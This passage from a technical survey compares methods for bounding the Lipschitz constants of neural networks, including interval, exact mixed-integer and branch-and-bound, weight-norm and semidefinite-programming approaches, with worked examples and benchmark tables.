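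pᵢ′ = pᵢ(zᵢ′ − Σpⱼzⱼ′)

Substituting this into the derivative produces products of four varying quantities, such as pᵢpⱼzⱼ′vᵢ. Shi and colleagues derive their tight relaxation only for the product of an activation's slope and a derivative. They note that using the 2019 product relaxation for that product would give bounds about as loose as RecurJac's.

DeepJ's rules for products, quotients and exponentials already cover attention, so a forward pass over dual intervals could bound attention's derivatives on a box. However, this method would treat the factors in each product as independent, and it would need a separate pass for each word-vector coordinate that is allowed to vary.

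## What do exact methods add, and where do they stop?

Intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxations allow combinations of slopes that no input produces, so they bound the slope of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) by 2, although the true slope is 1. Exact methods rule out such combinations by checking which neurons can be active together. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and the published experiments use networks with tens of neurons.

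### A search over activation patterns

An activation pattern records which neurons are active at an input. For a given pattern, every ReLU multiplies by 1 or 0, so the network is affine and has a single Jacobian:

J = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁

Each W is a weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Inputs that share an activation pattern form one linear piece of the network. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian J over all the patterns that occur in the region. Kinks can be left out of the search because an average of the Jacobians of neighbouring pieces never has a larger norm than the largest among those pieces.

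Exact methods are difficult to scale because there can be so many activation patterns. Ninety undecided neurons allow 2⁹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁷, though only some of them occur. The computation is easier when only one parameter, such as haze, varies. With one hidden layer, each neuron switches at most once as the haze level rises, so n neurons divide the range into at most n + 1 pieces, and one dual-number pass on each piece gives the exact constant. Each further layer can divide every existing piece again, so the number of pieces can multiply with depth.

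### Why no fast algorithm always works

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the global Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The problem is to decide, given two weight matrices with a ReLU layer between them and a number ℓ, whether the network's constant in the ℓ2 norm is at most ℓ. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers think that is impossible.

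This result leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always give a close estimate. Jordan and Dimakis show that none can for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. That size grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons.

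The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the size of the largest one is among the hardest quantities to approximate. The network has one input per vertex and first clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. Each vertex also has a neuron that is active only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so two adjacent vertices never have active neurons at the same time. The output weights make each active neuron add 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

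Take three vertices in a row, A–B–C. The largest independent set is A and C. When both of their neurons are active, the gradient is

(½, −½, 0) + (0, −½, ½) = (½, −1, ½)

The absolute values sum to 2, which is the size of the set and also the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant.

Under the same assumption, the theorem also implies that for every sound polynomial-time method, including DeepJ, there are networks on which the bound is too high by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier.

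### LipMIP: the search as an integer program

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. LipMIP, the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis, writes the whole calculation of a gradient in this form. For a network with one output, it proceeds as follows:

1. Bound every quantity in the forward and backward passes with interval arithmetic, as FastLip does.
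2. Give each undecided neuron a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the neuron's input z lies in [l, u], the inequalities l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua tie a to the sign of z.
3. Encode the forward pass, in which the neuron's output is az.
4. Encode the backward pass, which starts from the output weights and multiplies the derivative at each neuron by the same a.
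5. Maximise the norm of the resulting gradient. For the ℓ∞ norm on the inputs, this is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Each entry of unknown sign needs one more binary variable.

(Jordan and Dimakis print a different pair of inequalities for step 2, which would wrongly exclude some inputs.)

Steps 3 and 4 multiply a binary variable by a continuous one, which is not a linear operation. Four linear inequalities express it exactly. If v lies in [l, u], then y = av is equivalent to

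la ≤ y ≤ ua and v − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first pair forces y to be 0. If a = 1, the second pair forces y to equal v.

Both passes use the same binary variables, so the slopes in the gradient have to match an actual input. Interval methods don't enforce this, but they supply the ranges [l, u]. Tighter ranges leave fewer neurons undecided, so the exact method needs fewer binary variables.

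### When the chain rule gives the true Jacobian

If z is 0, the inequalities in step 2 allow a to be either 0 or 1. This doesn't make the result wrong if every combination of choices also occurs at inputs right beside that point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this holds for networks in general position. A neuron's switching surface is the set of network inputs at which the neuron's own input is zero. For a network with a d-dimensional input, general position means that the switching surfaces of any k neurons intersect only in pieces of dimension d − k, and don't intersect at all if k exceeds d. A point on k surfaces then borders linear pieces of the network with all 2ᵏ on/off patterns of those k neurons.

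The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fails this condition, because it has one input and both of its neurons switch at 0. For x in [−1, 1], the program is to maximise a₁ + a₂, the derivative, subject to

a₁ − 1 ≤ x ≤ a₁ and a₂ − 1 ≤ −x ≤ a₂

If x is positive, a₁ must be 1 and a₂ must be 0. If x is negative, the values swap. The binary variables therefore sum to 1 at every nonzero x, and the derivative is exactly 1. At x = 0, however, both may be 1, so a solver that maximises the sum will return 2.

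A tiny change to one bias removes the problem. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.001), the neurons switch at 0 and −0.001 and are never active together, so LipMIP returns the true constant, 1. A change in the other direction gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.001 − x), whose neurons are both active between 0 and 0.001. The true constant of that network is 2, the same value LipMIP wrongly returns for the original network. An arbitrarily small change to a bias can therefore double the true constant.

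### Stopping early

An integer solver keeps an upper bound on the maximum and the value of the best solution found so far, and runs until the two are equal. Stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. The quickest option, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP, lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program once.

The table shows how much time early stopping saved on two sets of small networks, one with random weights and one trained on synthetic data. The region is the unit cube, in which each input ranges from 0 to 1. The gap is the remaining relative difference between the solver's upper bound and its best solution.

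| Stopping point | Random: excess over true constant | Random: time | Trained: excess over true constant | Trained: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipLP | 462% | 0.02 s | 390% | 0.03 s |
| Gap of 100% | 92% | 133 s | 70% | 15 s |
| Gap of 10% | 9% | 356 s | 9% | 51 s |
| Gap of 1% | 0.7% | 358 s | 0.6% | 60 s |
| Exact | 0 | 363 s | 0 | 60 s |

The solver took 37% of the full time on the random networks and 24% on the trained ones to find a bound within a factor of two. Reaching a gap of 10% took 98% and 85%, respectively. Stopping early therefore helps mainly when a rough bound is enough.

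### What the exact values revealed

Exact values let us measure how much the faster methods overestimate the local Lipschitz constant. On the small digit network, FastLip's interval bounds were 63% too high, while LipLP's bounds were 39% too high and took 0.23 seconds to compute. LipMIP, the exact method, took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

The errors were much larger on networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data and analysed over the whole unit cube. FastLip's bounds were 388% too high and LipLP's 362%, while LipMIP took 39 seconds on average. For disturbances measured in the ℓ1 norm, LipLP's linear program gave no improvement over FastLip's intervals, with both methods averaging errors of 43% on the digit network and 168% on random networks.

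Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to compare ways of training a network with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons. The true Lipschitz constant rose during training under every method they tried. Penalizing the squared weights left it higher than using no penalty, contrary to what one might expect. Training on adversarial examples kept it lowest.

In another experiment, the true constant rose only slightly as the networks were made wider, while the absolute error of the faster estimates kept growing. The differences between these networks' fast estimates were therefore mostly due to error.

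Exact computation can take minutes even on very small networks. LipMIP averaged 363 seconds on random networks with only 32 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

### LipBaB: cutting along the switching surfaces

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, find the exact constant without an integer solver. Their algorithm is a branch and bound that works for any ℓp norm, including ℓ2, and cuts the input region along the neurons' switching surfaces:

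1. Write each neuron's input as a linear expression and use its range to decide whether the neuron is active, inactive or undecided. The output of an undecided neuron becomes a new variable, which later expressions share, so it can still cancel.
2. Multiply the weight matrices with slope intervals of [1, 1], [0, 0] or [0, 1] to get an interval Jacobian, and compute an upper bound from it.
3. Take the case with the highest bound and choose an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. Its input is a linear expression in the network's inputs, because every neuron before it is decided. Create one case where the expression is positive and one where it is negative.
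4. Use linear programming to check which states the following neurons can still have in each case, and fix those that have only one.
5. Bound the new cases and repeat. When the case with the highest bound has no undecided neurons, that bound is the exact constant.

The linear programs discard combinations that no input produces. The branching of Shi and colleagues relies on bound propagation alone.

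For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipBaB's first interval bound is 2. It then splits the input into the cases x > 0 and x < 0. In each case the second neuron has one possible state and the derivative is 1, so the exact constant is 1. The strict inequalities exclude x = 0, so the algorithm does not need to assume general position. Any number of stacked copies also needs only one split, because the sign of x determines the state of every neuron. Before that split, the interval bound for ten copies was 1,024.

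The software is less strict than the theory because its linear-programming solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the software may in rare cases accept an impossible pattern and return too high a value. This could happen in this example, because x = 0 only just fails to satisfy both x > 0 and −x > 0.

Every split produces two cases that contain inputs, so the search creates at most 2p − 1 cases for a region with p linear pieces. The table gives results for the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest network takes four flower measurements, each from 0 to 1, and the others take ten synthetic inputs, each from 0 to 0.1.

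| Neurons per hidden layer | First interval bound | Exact constant | Ratio | Time to exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 0.06 s |
| 15, 10 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 0.27 s |
| 20, 15, 10 | 183.0 | 72.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 s |
| 30, 30, 30 | 272.4 | 39.1 | 7.0 | 60 s |

The first bound never took more than 0.2 seconds to compute. Its overestimate grew with the size of the network, and so did the time needed to remove that overestimate. This time rose twentyfold between the last two rows. For the largest network, LipBaB took 19 seconds to guarantee a bound within a factor of two of the exact constant. That bound was 63.0, which is 61% above the exact constant.

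### Refining boxes instead

The domain-theoretic algorithm of Zhou and colleagues keeps ordinary interval enclosures and shrinks the boxes. For a network with one output, it works as follows:

1. Enclose the gradient on each box with the interval chain rule, and compute an interval for its norm.
2. Take the highest lower endpoint and the highest upper endpoint over all boxes. The true constant lies between them.
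3. Discard every box whose upper endpoint is below the highest lower endpoint, since the maximum cannot be there.
4. Halve the remaining boxes along every axis and repeat, until the two endpoints are close enough or the number of rounds or boxes reaches a limit.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops and that its result is sound wherever it stops. They also prove completeness, meaning that with no limit on rounds or boxes, the result converges to the maximum of what the chain rule gives at single points. For a differentiable network, the chain rule gives the exact gradient at each point, so both endpoints converge to the true local constant.

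In the haze example with the tanh network, halving the range roughly halved the excess of 0.045. At that rate, six halvings would bring it below 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues claim the same convergence for ReLU networks in general position, but a small network is a counterexample. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the square [−1, 1]², a network can compute x₁ as ReLU(x₁ + 2) − 2. The two switching surfaces, x₁ = −2 and x₁ = x₂, cross at one point, so the network is in general position. Its ℓ∞ constant is 1.

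If s is the slope of the neuron that switches on the diagonal, the gradient is (1 − s, s), and the absolute values of its entries always sum to 1. On a box that the diagonal crosses, s ranges over [0, 1], and the interval gradient lets each entry range over [0, 1] independently, so the upper endpoint of the norm is 2. Some boxes always lie on the diagonal, however small they are, so the algorithm never narrows its answer beyond [1, 2]. The proof relies on the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis, which uses the same s in both entries, but a box doesn't preserve that link. The bound of 2 is still sound, but LipBaB gets 1 by cutting along the diagonal.

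DeepJ's input splitting has the same limitation. But with a single haze parameter, a narrow enough piece will usually contain only one undecided neuron. Two ordinary dual-number passes, one with that neuron active and one with it inactive, would then give the exact slopes on the piece.

The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues does have an advantage in rounding, because it uses interval arithmetic with adjustable precision and outward rounding. LipMIP and LipBaB use floating-point solvers, so their answers are exact only up to the solver's tolerance.

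The amount of computation refinement needs depends mostly on the number of inputs, d, because each round splits a box into 2ᵈ smaller ones. If the algorithm discards nothing, six rounds produce 64 boxes for one input, 4,096 for two and about 10¹⁸ for ten. Discarding helps most when the gradient's norm has a sharp peak. In a ReLU network, the norm is constant on each linear piece, so the algorithm has to keep every box inside a piece that attains the maximum. For max(x₁, x₂), the norm is 1 on both sides of the diagonal, so the algorithm can never discard a box.

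## How do weight-norm and semidefinite-programming bounds compare?

Weight-norm methods, at the opposite extreme from exact methods, bound the Lipschitz constant using only the weight matrices. They often take milliseconds and don't require a specified region. Semidefinite programs take longer but still run on networks with thousands of neurons. Nearly all of this work uses the ℓ2 norm, and much of it bounds the global constant.

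### Multiplying the norms of the layers

An affine layer with weight matrix W increases the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most ‖W‖, its operator norm. An activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh, never increases a distance. Following two inputs through the network therefore gives

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

In the ℓ2 norm, each factor is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W, which is the most W can stretch any vector. The power method estimates this value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a sound bound needs a small safety margin.

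A network with two inputs shows why the product can be loose:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁, y₂ = 3h₂

Both layers have norm 3, so the product is 9. But y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂, each with a slope of at most 3, so the true constant is 3. The first layer stretches x₁ the most and the second stretches h₂ the most, so no change in the input is stretched fully by both layers. In a deep network, each pair of neighbouring layers can add another such mismatch.

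### AutoLip and SeqLip

AutoLip, which Scaman and Virmaux introduced in 2018, extends the norm product to other programs. It runs forward through the program and bounds the Lipschitz constant of each intermediate quantity with respect to the input. At each operation, it multiplies each argument's bound by the largest partial derivative the operation can have for that argument, then adds the products. For a plain feedforward network, this gives the norm product.

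Despite its name and its forward order, AutoLip does not enclose derivatives over a chosen region. The difference shows in a version of an example from the paper:

f(x) = log(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − sin x|

AutoLip gives 1/2 for the first term and 1/2 + 1 for the second, for a total of 2. This is the exact global Lipschitz constant, because the slope comes arbitrarily close to 2 at large x. But on the range from 1 to 1.5, the slope never exceeds 0.35 in absolute value. A forward pass over dual intervals shows that x/2 − sin x is negative throughout this range and encloses the derivative of f in [−0.12, 0.38]. AutoLip still gives 2 because it takes each maximum over all possible values and adds absolute values. It also gives no finite bound for the product of two varying quantities, because the product's partial derivatives are unbounded over the whole input space.

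SeqLip, from the same paper, reduces the mismatch between neighbouring layers. It splits the network's Jacobian into one factor per activation layer and finds the largest norm of each factor over all slopes from 0 to 1. The two-input network has only one factor, and SeqLip returns the exact constant, 3.

Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much this can gain. If each matrix stretches mainly one direction, and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer, every activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices, that is π⁴, or nearly 100. Trained networks gained less:

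| Network | AutoLip | SeqLip | Largest slope found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |
| 10 layers, convolutional, MNIST | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet, an early image classifier | 36 million | 5.5 million | none reported |

The SeqLip figures for the last two networks are estimates, not sound bounds. Layers with more than about 20 neurons have too many slope combinations to check every one, so the program searches for the maximum and may miss it. It also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

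### LipSDP: slopes as quadratic constraints

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound all the layers in one optimisation problem, which they call LipSDP. It compares two arbitrary inputs that differ by Δx. Suppose the input of a hidden neuron then differs by Δz and its output by Δh. Since the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, Δh lies between 0 and Δz, which is equivalent to the quadratic constraint

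Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest number ρ for which some nonnegative multipliers tᵢ, one per neuron, satisfy

‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of Δx and Δh. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

In the two-input network, ρ = 9 works with t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 9. The left-hand side becomes

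−(3Δx₁ − Δh₁)² − 9(Δx₂ − Δh₂)²

which is never positive. The bound is √9 = 3, the exact constant.

In general, the condition is that a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Its diagonal blocks are −ρI and W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T, and its off-diagonal blocks are TW₁ and its transpose, where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The unknowns ρ and T appear linearly, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find. The ℓ2 norm suits this approach because its square is quadratic, like the constraints on the neurons. The ℓ∞ norm lacks this property and needs a different formulation.

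LipSDP has three variants:

- LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, as above.
- LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but looser. In the two-input network, the best shared multiplier is 5, and the bound rises from 3 to 5.
- LipSDP-Network adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons, but these constraints are not always true.

The coupling constraints require the difference between two neurons' output changes to lie between 0 and the difference between their input changes. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1, and the input of another rises from −2 to 0. The difference between the input changes is 1 − 2 = −1, but the difference between the output changes is 1 − 0 = 1, which is outside the required range of −1 to 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, mention a published counterexample and compare their method only with the other two variants.

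Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP's bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants of MNIST networks. They infer this from the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. However, this norm can exceed the true constant of a ReLU network. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the true constant is 1, but the norm and LipSDP's bound are both 2.

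The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it grows with both width and depth. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani say the computation is on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues split a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This took about 12 minutes, but it made the bound loose in the same way as the norm product wherever two pieces met.

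### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

Each constraint in LipSDP involves only two neighbouring layers, so most blocks of the large matrix are zero. ECLipsE uses this structure to replace the large matrix inequality with an equivalent sequence of small ones. After layer i, a matrix Mᵢ summarises all the layers so far by guaranteeing

Δhᵢᵀ Mᵢ Δhᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖²

where Δhᵢ is now the vector of changes in the outputs of layer i. The calculation starts from M₀ = I and proceeds by

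Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer i. At the output layer, with weight matrix W and the last summary M, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

The decomposition is exact if the multipliers are given. But ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time, without considering weight matrices beyond the next one, so its bound can be slightly above LipSDP's. It solves one small semidefinite program per layer, so its computation grows linearly with depth. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes a single multiplier per layer from a formula, without a solver. The formula guarantees that the bound never exceeds the norm product. In the two-input network, ECLipsE returns 3 and ECLipsE-Fast returns 6.5.

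Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on ReLU networks with random weights, four inputs and one output:

| Method | Bound, 20 layers of 80 neurons | Time | Bound, 100 layers of 100 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 4.02 | not reported | 95.3 | not reported |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.54 | 0.05 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.53 | 125 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 3.08 | 28 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
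| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.08 | 303 s | none | over 15 min |

ECLipsE gives bounds close to those of LipSDP-Neuron in about a tenth of the time. Neither improves much on the norm product, as the best bound is 24% lower than the product on the smaller network and 39% lower on the larger one. ECLipsE is also slow on wide layers, and failed to finish within 30 minutes on networks with 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer.

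### ECLipsE-Gen-Local: slopes within a region

LipSDP and ECLipsE assume that every slope can be anything from 0 to 1, so their bounds are global. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* narrows the slopes to those that can occur in a given ℓ2 ball. At each layer, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Bound how far each neuron's input can move per unit of change in the network's input. This is the square root of a diagonal entry of Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ.
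2. Multiply that bound by the radius of the ball. The neuron's input stays within this distance of its value at the centre.
3. Find the lowest and highest slope of the activation over that range.
4. Choose the multipliers using these slopes, update the summary matrix, and move to the next layer.

(The paper's formula for the highest slope of tanh fails if the range contains zero, where the slope reaches 1.)

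If these ranges show that each ReLU neuron in a layer is either active throughout the ball or inactive throughout it, the layer is affine there, and the algorithm multiplies its weights into those of the next layer. When the ball is small enough for this to hold in every layer, the only remaining matrix is the network's Jacobian, and the bound is the Jacobian's exact norm.

The experiments confirm this on a network with five inputs, 30 layers of 128 neurons, and leaky ReLU activations with slope 0.01 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The norm product is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian at the centre of the ball has norm 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the bounds fell by many orders of magnitude. The bound with one multiplier per neuron dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound with one per layer at 1/125. Both then came close to 0.0015, which is a lower bound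 on the local constant, so they were nearly exact.

A forward pass over dual intervals also becomes exact once every neuron is decided, because each derivative interval then shrinks to a single number. The two methods could differ in how small the region must be before this happens, but the experiments do not test that.

On larger networks with a ball of radius 1, the most accurate version gave bounds up to a billion times smaller than those of LipSDP split into ten-layer pieces. The new bound is local and LipSDP's is global, so the gap partly reflects how flat the network is in that ball. With 60 layers, the new method was also generally faster, even though it used one core and split LipSDP used three.

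The gain was smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on large Jacobians, the norm product was 236. Local bounds computed around sampled images, with one multiplier per layer, increased the average guaranteed ℓ2 distance by a factor of 6.1.

### Loop transformation

Loop transformation, the basis of a method called LipLT, gives a bound between the norm product and a semidefinite program in both tightness and computation. It splits each activation into z/2 and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. For one hidden layer, this gives

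L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so mismatched directions can cancel. In the two-input network, the bound is 3/2 + 9/2 = 6, while the norm product is 9. A local version uses the slopes that can occur in the region and leaves a remainder only for undecided neurons. If h₁ is always active and h₂ is undecided, the bound falls to 4.5. Since these bounds consist of matrix norms, a training procedure can differentiate them with respect to the weights and penalise large values. In 2023, Fazlyab, Entesari, Roy and Chellappa used loop transformation this way to train more robust classifiers.

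### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

DeepJ's published bounds use the ℓ∞ norm, so comparing them with these ℓ2 bounds requires a conversion. The ℓ2 norm of a vector with n entries is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √n times it. Applying this to the inputs and outputs gives the following factors:

| Conversion | Multiply the bound by | MNIST, ten classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | √(number of inputs) | 28 | 55 |
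| ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | √(number of outputs) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An ℓ2 bound of 5 on an MNIST network therefore guarantees only an ℓ∞ bound of 140. If another method gives an ℓ∞ bound of 100 for the same network, that is a stronger ℓ∞ guarantee, even though 100 is 20 times as large as 5.

The factor can't be lowered in general, because the sum of n inputs has an ℓ2 constant of √n and an ℓ∞ constant of n. Fazlyab and colleagues give a conversion formula that returns the ℓ2 bound unchanged when applied to ℓ∞ on both sides. For the sum of 784 inputs, it would give 28, but the true ℓ∞ constant is 784. The formula is valid only if the output norm is ℓp with p at most 2 and the input norm is ℓq with q at least 2.

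A local bound also requires converting the region. To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius r around an MNIST image, ECLipsE-Gen-Local would have to analyse an ℓ2 ball of radius 28r. Many more neurons may be undecided in this larger ball, which can increase the bound even before it is multiplied by the conversion factor.

### Where the methods could meet

Most of these difficulties disappear when there is only one perturbation parameter. The input is then one number, with the same size in every norm, and the region is an interval, which is also an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 bound is also a valid ℓ∞ bound, and with ten classes the true ℓ2 constant is at most 3.2 times the true ℓ∞ constant.

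Haze would allow a direct test, since one can merge it into the network's first layer and run ECLipsE-Gen-Local on the result. The papers on DeepJ and the ECLipsE methods do not report such a test, so they do not establish which method gives the tighter bound.

Contrast and rotation are harder to include, because semidefinite methods need a quadratic constraint or a similar description for each kind of layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extends these methods to convolutional, residual and pooling layers, among others, but not to the division in contrast or the branches in rotation. For contrast, one could multiply the filter's local constant by a semidefinite bound on the network, as DeepJ's baseline does with the norm product. That would replace the baseline's loosest factor but would still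 not account for any cancellation between the filter and the network.

Numerical errors also affect the guarantee, because semidefinite solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and may return multipliers that slightly violate the matrix inequality. ECLipsE-Gen-Local checks each solution and, if the check fails, switches to a simpler version for that layer. The check uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whereas DeepJ's rounding-sound mode accounts for rounding at every step.
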